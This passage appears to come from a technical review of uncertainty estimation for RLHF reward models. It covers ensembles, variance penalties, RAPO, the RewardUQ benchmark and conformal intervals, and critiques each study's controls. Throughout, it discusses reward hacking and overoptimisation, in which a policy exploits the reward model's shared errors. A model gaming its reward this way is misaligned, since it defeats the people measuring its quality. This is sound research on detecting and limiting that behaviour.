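Reversal explains much less on HelpSteer2, where it would raise the ordinary models only to about 0.52. The classifier, which was trained on individual ratings, reaches 0.648. This is the best evidence here that predicting a distribution helps. Even so, its uncertainty estimate could merely reflect its mean predicted rating. If the classifier predicts a single-peaked distribution for most responses, the product of its probabilities for 1 and 5 will be highest when the mean is near 3. Zhang and colleagues did not compare responses with equal means.

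### What an AUROC near 0.6 means for 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs and can send 200 to human reviewers. The table assumes the detection scores of diverging and other pairs follow normal distributions with the same spread. It gives two versions for MultiPref because Zhang and colleagues describe the target as "significantly diverging" preferences, which could mean the larger or the smaller group.

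| | MultiPref, all diverging pairs | MultiPref, strong preferences on both sides | HelpSteer2, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.648 |
| Diverging pairs per 1,000 | 390 | 110 | 240 |
| Diverging pairs among the 200 flagged | 106 | 35 | 78 |
| Expected from 200 random pairs | 78 | 22 | 48 |
| Diverging pairs missed | 284 | 75 | 162 |

The flag helps reviewers find more contested pairs than they would by chance, but it misses about seven in ten. A developer could use it to choose pairs for extra annotation, but it would be a poor basis for assuming that unflagged pairs are uncontroversial.

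Part of the shortfall comes from the labels. If 90% of people prefer response 1, a panel of four will contain at least one dissenter 34% of the time. If people split 60 to 40, all four will agree 16% of the time. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, a detector given the true split for each pair would reach an AUROC of only 0.76. More annotators per pair would give a fairer test.

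Zhang and colleagues also tried their classifier on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' requests. They ranked the prompts by predicted disagreement, averaged over five models' responses, and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and another eight had unclear requests. The judge always preferred the response that complied, so it penalises models for defensible refusals. The classifier looks useful for this purpose, but they did not label a random sample of 50 prompts for comparison.

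### Matching the vote with several reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) represent disagreement with a weighted set of reward models instead of a variance. They train the set to reproduce the annotators' vote on each pair of responses, which they call pairwise calibration. If 60% of annotators prefer response 1, models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher.

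A small set of models is provably enough, since the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the predicted vote share. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but an approximate one can be built step by step by training each new model on the error that the earlier ones leave.

An average reward can favour one response even when most of the models favour the other. If three equally weighted models give response 1 margins of +3, −1 and −1 over response 2, the average favours response 1, but two of the three models favour response 2.

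Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a collection of Reddit summaries. On all four, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single deterministic model, which always predicts a unanimous vote for the majority's choice. That baseline is easy to beat. When the majority's share is p, the baseline's squared error is (1 − p)², while predicting an even split gives (p − 0.5)². The first exceeds the second by 0.75 − p, so predicting an even split for every pair does better whenever the average majority share is below 75%, as it is on MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The Reddit result is stronger evidence, because the average there is 84%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares would have been a fairer baseline on all four, since it can also predict a 60% vote.

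Pairwise calibration also cannot guarantee that the trained models correspond to real groups of people, however many models are used. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same vote shares.

### Newer tests with repeated judgements

Wang, He and colleagues compared their reward model, which generates samples of the reward, with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. They grouped responses by how far apart the helpfulness ratings were and checked how often the model's samples fell into separate clusters. The samples did so for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within 1 point of each other, 55.5% of those with a gap of at least 2, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Separate clusters would have an AUROC of 0.59 as a yes-or-no predictor of a gap of at least 2, in the same range as Zhang and colleagues' results.

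The samples also resembled the human ratings more closely than did a baseline that gives every response the same overall distribution of ratings. Matching the raters' distribution would require moving the model's helpfulness ratings by 0.80 points on average, compared with 1.03 for the baseline's. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others. The baseline ignores the predicted mean, so some of the model's advantage may come from predicting which responses are good. A better control would give each response the typical distribution of ratings for its predicted mean. The clusters need the same control, because a mean near the middle of the scale leaves the most room for both high and low ratings.

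Reward scores are also less reliable for responses that people disagree about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many human ratings of answers to open-ended questions and found that reward models' scores correlated less with those ratings where annotators disagreed most. The correlation also fell among responses of similar quality, so a flag for disagreement may partly identify responses that are close in quality.

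*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* holds out one annotator's vote on each HelpSteer3 pair, keeps the pair if the others all chose the same response, and checks whether the strength of their preference predicts the held-out vote. Researchers could also test σ this way, by checking whether, among pairs with similar margins, the held-out annotator disagrees with the others more often when σ is large.

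Even this would not show whether the disagreement is lasting. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split of anonymous votes fits three situations. Everyone may be choosing at random, half the people may always prefer one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but the form forces them to choose. Each situation calls for a different reaction, so a developer might average out the randomness, personalise answers for lasting differences, or ask for more information when people have no preference.

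Annotators can show indifference by abstaining, but finding lasting disagreement requires asking the same person twice. Suppose two different people disagree about a pair 50% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 20% of the time. The 30-point gap comes from stable differences between people. If both rates were 50%, all of the disagreement would come from individuals' answers varying from one moment to the next. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 ordinary votes per question and up to 64 repeated ones. Real datasets have a handful of votes per pair, so researchers would have to pool the repeats over many similar pairs, such as those with a large predicted σ.

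## Disagreement among separately trained reward models

Most of the variances discussed so far came from an extra output on the reward model. An ensemble instead uses the spread of several reward models' scores, which avoids fitting a variance to labels that may not determine it. The spread should be large where scores are wrong and grow as a policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, but in practice this holds only some of the time, and the spread can restate the reward too.

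### How closely the spread tracks errors

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test with ensembles of language models, ranging from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters and fine-tuned on human comparisons of summaries. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model but differed in the random starting weights of the last layer and in their training data. Each member ignored a random half of the comparisons and counted the rest twice.

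The first experiment used the spread to decide which comparisons to label. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and requested a label for the one the members disagreed on most. After 4,096 labels, choosing comparisons this way gave no better accuracy than choosing them at random.

To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as correct. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, so they knew the correct preference probability for every pair and could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between this error and the disagreement among ensemble members was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. The larger figure corresponds to about 13% of the variation in error.

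Sampling noise explains part of the difference between the two figures. A variance estimated from three ensemble members has a typical error as large as the variance itself. With 42 members the typical error is about 22%, so noise can't explain why the correlation was still so low.

The correlation of 0.36 may even overstate how well disagreement tracks error, because both depend on the margin. Gleave and Irving measured disagreement about the probability that the first summary wins. Suppose the members' margins always have a standard deviation of 0.5. Their probabilities then have a standard deviation of about 0.125 around a margin of 0, where the sigmoid is steep, but only 0.023 around a margin of 3, where it is nearly flat. A mistake of a given size in the margin also changes the probability less where the sigmoid is flat, so the measured error shrinks too. Disagreement and error would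 therefore both fall as the margin grows, and would be correlated even if the members disagreed for reasons unrelated to their mistakes. Comparing pairs with similar margins would remove this effect.

### Errors that every member shares

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensembles had too little variety because every member started from the same pretrained model. The spread of the members' scores can reveal only errors that differ between members. Suppose five reward models give the padded tip from the earlier example scores of 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21, although it deserves a 3. The standard deviation is only 0.7, but the average is 17 too high.

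Averaging more models doesn't reduce an error they all share. If the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 2 and each model's independent part has a standard deviation of 1, a single model's typical error is 2.24. Averaging five models lowers it to 2.05, and no number of models can bring it below 2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the best policy for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

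*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested whether more varied ensembles work better, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among samples. A policy that scored better on one reward model often scored no better on another trained on the same data. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better than those that differed only in fine-tuning seeds, which supports the suspicion about a common pretrained model. Both kinds outperformed single reward models. But several kinds of reward hacking persisted even with separately pretrained members, because all the members made similar errors.

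Pretraining several language models is expensive, and the reward models built on them can still share errors from the human labels. If annotators prefer long answers, every reward model will learn to prefer them.

Developers more often share as much of the network as possible. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three linear outputs to one 1.3-billion-parameter model and trained a policy with PPO, with a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. The policy overoptimised less than one trained on a single score. However, outputs that share a network can differ only in how they weight its features. If the network represents a padded answer and a useful one in the same way, each output will give both answers the same score.

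### How a private offset inflates the spread

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much ten reward models disagreed about the same responses. The models are linear outputs on one frozen 2-billion-parameter language model, trained on the same preference data, and they score responses from 1 to 20. For each RewardBench pair, the researchers computed the variance across models of the better response's score and of the difference between the two responses' scores.

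| RewardBench category | Score: median variance | Score: mean variance | Difference: median variance | Difference: mean variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 4.22 | 1.38 | 2.37 |
| Chat Hard | 4.53 | 4.95 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 5.56 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 4.71 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, which looks like serious disagreement. Much of it has no effect on which response wins, because it comes from the private constants that Xu and colleagues warned about. Here is an invented case with three models:

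| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Response B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| A minus B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The models agree completely that A is better by 2 points, yet each response's score has a variance of 9.

If the models' errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the variance of the score difference in the real ensemble would be about twice the variance of a single score. For reasoning that would be 9.4, and the measured variance is about 1% of that. For chat the measured variance is 28% of what independent errors would give, so the models disagree about some chat preferences. The near-perfect agreement on reasoning doesn't show that the preferences are right, since ten outputs on one frozen network share many errors.

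The offsets probably come from the comparison loss. Suppose one feature of the network records the language of the prompt. It has nearly the same value for both responses, so it cancels in every comparison, and training hardly changes its random initial weight in each output. Each output then adds its own constant to the score of every answer to a French prompt. If a developer sends the responses with the largest score variance to human reviewers, the reviewers could get many French answers that the models rank the same way.

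Offsets can also distort comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Suppose three models have offsets of 0, 3 and 6. Without the offsets, their scores are 1, 0 and −1 for one response and −1, 0 and 1 for another, so the variance is 1 for both. With the offsets included, the scores are 1, 3 and 5 for the first response and −1, 3 and 7 for the second, and the variances are 4 and 16. An uncertainty penalty would then favour the first response without good reason. Developers can avoid this by subtracting each model's average score over several responses to the prompt before measuring the spread.

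### What conservative scores gain

The best-known evidence for ensembles comes from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-reward design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in random seed. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus λ times the variance.

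In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, all three methods improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% with noisy labels. The plain average doesn't use uncertainty, so much of this gain must come from averaging. Sun and colleagues' policies also took somewhat longer to deteriorate when trained against the average of five models than against one. Using uncertainty did seem to help with noisy labels, where the plain average eventually overoptimised and the two conservative scores did not.

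In reinforcement learning, the conservative scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. With noisy labels, they needed a KL coefficient of only 0.01 to eliminate it, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which significantly reduced gold reward. The conservative scores matched or beat a single model at every KL coefficient that Coste and colleagues tried. This is close to a control that retunes the single model's KL coefficient, and it means that the ensemble's benefit goes beyond extra restraint. A better test of whether the variance contributes to that benefit is to compare the conservative scores with the ensemble's plain average at its own best KL coefficient, but the paper shows that comparison only as curves.

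### Uncertainty during a training run

Coste and colleagues also tracked the ensemble's variance during training. When the policy maximised the plain average, the variance almost tripled without label noise and rose about 2.5 times with it. When the reward included the variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. This small rise is unsurprising, because the penalty trained the policy to avoid high-variance responses. The rise under the plain average is more interesting, because that objective does not include the variance.

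Even so, a rising reward could produce this increase in variance. Suppose three reward models rank every response identically but use slightly different scales, so that their scores are 0.8, 1 and 1.2 times a common value. A response with an average score of 2 gets 1.6, 2 and 2.4, with a variance of 0.16. A response with an average score of 6 gets 4.8, 6 and 7.2, with a variance of 1.44. The variance is exactly 0.04μ², where μ is the average score, so it would triple if the average score rose by 73%, even though the models would still agree on every ranking. Subtracting the variance from the average score would only cap the reward, which doesn't require an ensemble. Plotting the variance against the average score for responses from the whole run would show how much of the increase comes from rising scores.

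A cheaper way to follow uncertainty during training needs only one reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), Zhang, Ton and colleagues compute it from the features in the model's last layer. Write e for a response's features. The reward is a weighted sum of them, and the uncertainty is

U = b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b is a constant and M adds up the products eeᵀ over all responses in the training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. Suppose there are two features, and M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first feature is common in the training data and the second is rare. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.5b.

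The formula can understate uncertainty because M counts each response separately, while training uses only the difference between two responses. If both responses in every pair contained bullet points, the comparisons would carry no information about how to score bullet points, but their presence in M would still lower U. U can also restate the reward because, like Liu and colleagues' confidence interval, it grows in proportion to the response's features.

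Zhang and colleagues tested U with 13-billion-parameter gold models and 7-billion-parameter proxies. They set the KL coefficient to zero to provoke overoptimisation and recorded the policy's responses every 10 steps over 1,500 steps. The table gives the correlation between each uncertainty measure and the gap between proxy and gold reward, for a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset.

| Source of uncertainty | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
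|---|---|---|
| Last layer of one 7-billion-parameter model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Three 7-billion-parameter models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The correlations near 0.99 come from an easier test than the one in which Gleave and Irving found 0.36, because the gap grows as training goes on and anything else that grows steadily will correlate with it. For example, if the gap at five evenly spaced checkpoints is 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6, its correlation with the number of training steps is 0.985. The proxy reward will usually correlate strongly too, since the gap is the difference between it and the gold reward. A harder test would take responses with similar proxy rewards from a single checkpoint and check whether those with a larger U have a lower gold reward.

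The small models had a different problem on TL;DR, where they agreed more as the gap widened. A penalty based on their spread would have weakened just when it was needed. Using five small models instead of three didn't fix this, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that model size matters more than the number of models.

They also trained policies with the last-layer uncertainty, this time using reward models fitted to human preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers, and people decided the cases where its choice depended on the order of the answers. Policies trained with U subtracted from each reward beat ordinary PPO by 33.5% to 27.0% on dialogue, with the rest tied, and by 50% to 30% on summaries. The dialogue result is 67 wins to 54, which could easily be chance.

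Their main method, AdvPO, instead lowers its estimate of the policy's average reward by assuming the least favourable plausible weights. It beat PPO 31% to 20% on dialogue and 75% to 18% on summaries. But AdvPO also uses good reference answers. Against a version of PPO with the same references, its lead on summaries shrank to 55% to 39%, so the references account for much of the improvement there.

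### Ordinary responses and unfamiliar ones

A penalty affects every response from the first training step, long before the policy has found anything to exploit. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement is informative at that stage. They trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a gold model, then measured the correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold reward. It was −0.05 on ordinary samples from the starting policy and −0.70 on samples built to be unlike the training data.

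Early in training, when nearly all responses are ordinary, a penalty on disagreement mostly adds noise to the reward. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that applying such a penalty directly throughout training is not ideal. Suppose two ordinary responses have average scores of 1.2 and 1.0 and spreads of 0.5 and 0.2. Subtracting the spread gives 0.7 and 0.8, which reverses their order even though the spread is almost unrelated to quality. A third response exploits the reward model and has an average of 2.8 and a spread of 3. Subtracting the spread lowers its score to −0.2, as intended.

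A penalty with a threshold would keep the benefit without the noise. If developers subtract only the part of the spread above 1, the ordinary responses keep their scores of 1.2 and 1.0, and the third response falls to 0.8. Developers have to set the threshold using the spread on ordinary responses, and the penalty still misses any exploit that every member overrates.

How much harm the noise does depends on why the first correlation is low. Disagreement probably varies much less among ordinary responses than among unfamiliar ones, which weakens any correlation. A single straight-line relation with the same random scatter would produce both figures if disagreement varied about 20 times as widely in the unfamiliar samples. In that case, a penalty strong enough to matter for unfamiliar responses would barely change the rewards of ordinary ones. If the two ranges are more similar, the penalty's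 noise is a real drawback.

The stronger correlation also needs a control for the average score. Suppose the first model gives three responses a score of 2 each, while the second gives them 1.5, 0 and −2. The averages are 1.75, 1 and 0, and the gaps between the models are 0.5, 2 and 4. Each gap is 4 minus twice the average, so subtracting the gap from the average wouldn't change the ranking. Only the second model's scores distinguish the responses, and the average already reflects them. The unfamiliar samples may partly resemble this case.

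### Training that takes the variance into account

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses the variance, σ², to control how far the policy may move, rather than subtracting it from the reward. It describes ordinary PPO as maximising r − log(π/π₀), where π is the new policy's probability for a response and π₀ is the starting policy's. The variance-aware version maximises r − σ² log(π/π₀), which holds the policy closer to its starting point on responses with uncertain rewards.

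GPT-2 was fine-tuned 80 times with each method, using the same ten-output ensemble as in the RewardBench measurements. A larger reward model served as the gold reward for scoring the results.

| | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average gold reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of the gold reward across policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies that did no better than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

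The difference in average gold reward is not statistically significant, so only the spread improved. The narrower spread explains nearly all of the difference in the third row. If the starting policy has a gold reward of about 0.16, normal distributions with these averages and variances give 29% and 5%.

A more reliable outcome is useful, but the variance may have contributed little beyond a stronger KL penalty. On RewardBench's chat responses, this ensemble's σ² was typically around 4. If it was similar on GPT-2's responses, the variance-aware policies had a KL coefficient about four times as large as the ordinary ones. A larger coefficient keeps policies closer to their common starting point, so they differ less from one another. Much of σ² may also be private offset, which would make σ² more similar across responses and the method closer to a uniform increase in the coefficient. Training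 80 policies with a fixed coefficient of 4 would show whether it matters which responses have the larger variance.

The paper's six other comparisons share this problem. In these, a language model gave each response an interval of plausible scores between 1 and 100, and the midpoint served as the true reward. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the extra restraint could be much stronger, but the average true reward never changed by more than 0.04 points.

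The same researchers' newer method, RAPO, controls for distance better. In the revised version of *Risk-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee and colleagues replace each reward R with

(R − c) / σ²,

where c is an average reward that gives less weight to uncertain responses. Suppose c = 5. A response with a reward of 8 and a variance of 1 gets 3, and a response with a reward of 9 and a variance of 4 gets only 1. The penalty R − 0.1σ² would give them 7.9 and 8.6, which leaves the uncertain response ahead. RAPO pulls uncertain scores towards the average from both sides, so a response with a reward of 1 and a variance of 4 gets −1 instead of −4.

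The experiment used twenty linear outputs trained on a shared 1-billion-parameter model. Each output served in turn as the reward, and the variance came from the other nineteen, so the reward's own errors did not enter its uncertainty estimate. The comparison used each policy's last checkpoint within a given KL divergence of the starting policy. The table shows how often the policy's gold reward was no higher than the starting policy's.

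| | Pythia-1.4B, KL up to 1 | Pythia-1.4B, KL up to 8 | Qwen2.5-7B, KL up to 1 | Qwen2.5-7B, KL up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 16.2% | 37.8% | 36.3% | 64.3% |
| Penalty R − 0.1σ² | 16.3% | 37.2% | 33.8% | 62.3% |
| RAPO | 16.3% | 24.7% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

The reward models averaged only 58.6% accuracy on held-out pairs, which helps explain why ordinary PPO so often made the larger policy worse. The subtracted penalty made almost no difference. Its strength, λ = 0.1, came from Coste and colleagues' experiments with other reward models, and a λ that suits one reward scale may be far too small for another.

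A larger λ is not always better. In a simulation with 50 responses, where the variance was unrelated to the true reward, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increased the risk of ending up below the starting policy from 17% to 29%. Weighting the policy's movement by the known variance cut that risk to 5.5%. This fits the near-zero correlation that Bukharin and colleagues found on ordinary samples. If uncertain responses are no worse than others, subtracting their variance makes the reward less accurate, but giving less weight to noisy scores still makes sense.

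However, using the variance reduces risk only if the variance is estimated well enough. In another simulation, the risk was 3.4% when the variance was ignored, 5.2% when it was estimated from three reward models, and 2.3% when it was estimated from five.

RAPO's result on the larger policy is the strongest here for a method that uses ensemble variance, but it lacks a constant-σ control. Even with the same σ² for every response, RAPO would subtract c from the rewards. Ordinary PPO did not do this in the comparison, so part of the gain could come from the centring. With five outputs instead of twenty, RAPO's risk at a KL divergence of up to 1 rose from 5.5% to 19.7%, but ordinary PPO's risk also rose, from 36.3% to 54.3%. Ordinary PPO doesn't use the variance, so something besides the quality of the variance estimate must have changed. Shuffling the variances among responses with similar rewards,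 then retraining, would test whether RAPO depends on which scores the ensemble disagrees about.

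## What calibration benchmarks and coverage guarantees can show

Training policies is a slow and indirect way to test an uncertainty estimate, because the outcome also depends on λ, the KL coefficient and the scale of the reward. Two papers from 2026 use fixed datasets instead. *RewardUQ* measures how well four methods' confidence matches their accuracy, and Pan and colleagues build intervals that contain the true rating a guaranteed share of the time. A model can do well on either test even if its uncertainty depends only on the reward or is the same for every response.

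### Four methods and a shared assumption

Every method in *RewardUQ* gives each response a reward r and an uncertainty u, then forms an interval from r − cu to r + cu, where c is a fixed multiplier.

| Method | Source of u |
|---|---|
| MLP ensemble | Spread of 20 small networks that read one frozen language model |
| LoRA ensemble | Spread of 8 versions of a language model, each with its own small set of added weights |
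| Dropout | Spread of 20 passes through one fine-tuned model, each with a random part of the last representation switched off |
| Bayesian linear layer | A formula based on how much the training comparisons varied each feature |

The paper treats each true reward as fixed and attributes all the randomness to the annotators' choices, so u is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty. If 60% of annotators prefer the blunt answer to the bland one, a model with enough data should estimate the matching margin with almost no uncertainty, so u can be small even when people disagree.

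### Confident and right, confident and wrong

*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. The confident-true (CT) rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false (CF) rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. With w for the model's overall accuracy, the ranking score is

CT / (w + 0.2 × (1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2 × w).

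The value 0.2 is a compromise. At 0, the score would ignore accuracy and only compare how often the model is confident when right with how often it is confident when wrong. At 1, the score would equal CT − CF.

A positive margin means that the model ranks the pair correctly. If every interval has the same half-width h, two intervals do not overlap if and only if the margin is larger than 2h, so "confident" means only that the margin is large. In this invented example, h is 0.6 and the model is confident at margins above 1.2.

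| Pair | Margin | Right? | Confident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| D | −0.5 | No | No |

The accuracy is 0.75, the CT rate is 0.5 and the CF rate is 0, which gives a ranking score of 0.63. With no uncertainty, the model would be confident about every pair and score 0.31. The constant width doubles the score, although it contains no information about any response. The highest possible score at this accuracy is 0.94, which requires the model to be confident about pair C but not pair D. Their margins are equally large, so the model could reach that score only if its uncertainty estimates contained information that the margins don't.

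The benchmark therefore needs a constant-σ control. Researchers would keep each model's rewards, give every response the same width, chosen on validation data, and recompute the score. Only an improvement over this control would count in favour of u. *RewardUQ* does not report such a control, and its public code includes only the four methods. An appendix covers zero uncertainty, but not a constant positive width.

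The score also depends on the multiplier c. Doubling h to 1.2 in the example leaves the model confident only about pair A and halves the score to 0.31. The experiments used a multiplier of 2 for the MLP ensemble and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come from overall width, and tuning c separately for each trained model would remove those differences.

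### Contested pairs and shared errors

The ranking score is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that rewards are fixed. Suppose annotators agree 95% of the time on half of the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the rest, and a model predicts every true reward exactly. Its intervals should have zero width, so it is counted as confident on every pair and as wrong whenever the recorded vote went to the less popular response. Its ranking score is 0.35. Widening its intervals enough to mark the 60–40 pairs as uncertain would raise the score to 0.51. A constant half-width of 0.5 would do this automatically, because those pairs have small margins. A model can therefore get a high score by flagging close votes, even though u is supposed to represent ignorance.

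The overlap test also doesn't account for errors that two responses share. In the earlier ensemble, the three members scored one response 5, 8 and 11 and the other 3, 6 and 9. All three give the first response a margin of 2, but with a multiplier of 2 the intervals run from 2 to 14 and from 0 to 12, so they overlap and the prediction counts as unconfident. The loss term that keeps scores centred on zero should reduce these shared errors, but the search for good settings switched it off for three of the MLP ensemble's ten starting models.

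The Bayesian layer has a version of the same problem. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' last-layer method, it uses the difference between the two responses' features. But a feature that records only the prompt cancels out of that difference, so the uncertainty about its weight remains. That uncertainty widens both responses' intervals, although it can't affect which response wins. Computing one interval for the margin, instead of one for each response, would solve this problem for all four methods.

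### Calibration of the bounds

The intervals also imply bounds on the probability that one response wins. The smallest plausible margin gives the lower bound, and the largest gives the upper bound. To check these bounds, *RewardUQ* groups pairs with similar lower bounds and compares the average bound with how often the response actually won. If the average bound is 70%, there is no penalty for a win rate of 75% and a 5-point penalty for a win rate of 65%. The average penalty is the expected bound calibration error. Upper bounds give the same figure, since an upper bound for one response implies a lower bound for the other.

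This measure detects intervals that are too narrow but not ones that are needlessly wide, because a lower bound of 1% for every pair would almost never incur a penalty. The width also doesn't have to vary, since any constant positive width gives an error of zero if the predicted probabilities are well calibrated.

A model with no uncertainty estimate can still have a low bound error. When the bounds have zero width, the bound error is exactly half of the ordinary calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed win rates. This is because each pair counts once in each order, so every prediction that is too high is matched by one that is equally too low, and only the high one adds to the bound error. When tuning the methods, the researchers rejected settings with a bound error above 0.01, so a model with no uncertainty estimate and a calibration error below 0.02 would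 have passed.

### Why the starting model matters so much

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, trained it on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and tested it on RewardBench. They started from either general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which were already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Because the LoRA ensemble and dropout take a lot of compute, the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

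Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and no method was best in every setting. The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the MLP ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. Both methods use a frozen language model and improved a lot when that model was already a reward model. Gains shrank as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

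The Skywork models' advantage may have little to do with uncertainty, because the ranking score rises with accuracy even if confidence is no better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. If a model is confident about 70% of the pairs it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, its score is 0.31 at 60% accuracy and 0.44 at 80%. The Skywork versions had both higher accuracy and higher CT rates. A better reward model also tends to have larger margins on the pairs it gets right, which raises the CT rate at any constant width.

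Starting from a trained reward model is still good practical advice. Most earlier work attached its uncertainty method to a general-purpose model, and would probably have gained more from using a trained reward model than from switching methods. The benchmark also shows that the bounds were seldom badly misleading on RewardBench, where the bound error typically stayed below 0.04, apart from a sharp rise for the MLP ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter model. It is still unclear whether any of the four methods beats a threshold on the margin.

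### Building an interval from quantiles

Pan and colleagues train on ratings, which fix the scale of the reward, unlike comparison data. Their network outputs a series of quantiles, fitted with the same kind of loss as Dorka's model, and uses the median as the reward. Eleven quantiles from 0% to 100%, for example, divide the range of ratings into ten bins, each of which should contain the rating 10% of the time. The bins are narrower where the network predicts that ratings are more concentrated.

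A calibration step called conformal prediction then sets the number of bins in each interval. For each held-out response, the procedure finds the narrowest single bin, then the narrowest run of two neighbouring bins, and so on until the run contains the actual rating. The number of bins in that run is the response's conformity score. With 99 held-out responses and a target of 90%, the procedure takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 9, every new response gets its own narrowest run of nine bins. All intervals have the same number of bins, but some intervals are wider than others because the bins vary in width.

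This procedure guarantees marginal coverage, meaning that the 90% holds on average over responses. If the new response comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, its conformity score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the network's quantiles are inaccurate.

The proof requires each longer run of bins to contain the shorter ones, which Pan and colleagues ensure by assuming that ratings have a single peak. Responses that split raters into two camps can break this assumption. Suppose four bins have widths of 0.1, 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The narrowest single bin is the first, but the narrowest pair is the last two. A rating in the first bin gets a conformity score of 1 but falls outside the two-bin interval. The proof may therefore fail for the contested responses that developers want to flag.

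### Four ways to reach 90%

A coverage guarantee for each response would be much more useful than one that holds only on average. Pan and colleagues prove that their intervals approach coverage for each response as the calibration data grow, provided that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones. That condition assumes most of what a developer wants to know, but some assumption is unavoidable. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that a method that guaranteed coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data, would need intervals of infinite average length.

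An invented example shows how weak a guarantee of average coverage is. Half of the responses are easy to score, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the other half are hard, with errors spread evenly between −3 and 3. Both kinds are equally common at every reward level. The table lists four rules for setting the interval's half-width, with the share of ratings each covers in brackets.

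| Rule | Easy responses | Hard responses | Average half-width | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to difficulty | 0.9 (90%) | 2.7 (90%) | 1.8 | 90% |
| Constant | 2.4 (100%) | 2.4 (80%) | 2.4 | 90% |
| 1.8 for high rewards, 3.6 for low ones | 1.8 or 3.6 (100%) | 1.8 or 3.6 (80%) | 2.7 | 90% |
| Backwards | 7.2 (100%) | 2.4 (80%) | 4.8 | 90% |

The constant rule is split conformal prediction in its simplest form. It takes the 90% quantile of the errors on held-out data and applies it to every response. In the next row, the interval width restates the predicted reward. The last rule makes intervals three times as wide for easy responses as for hard ones, and calibration compensates by widening every interval. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns of this uneven coverage.

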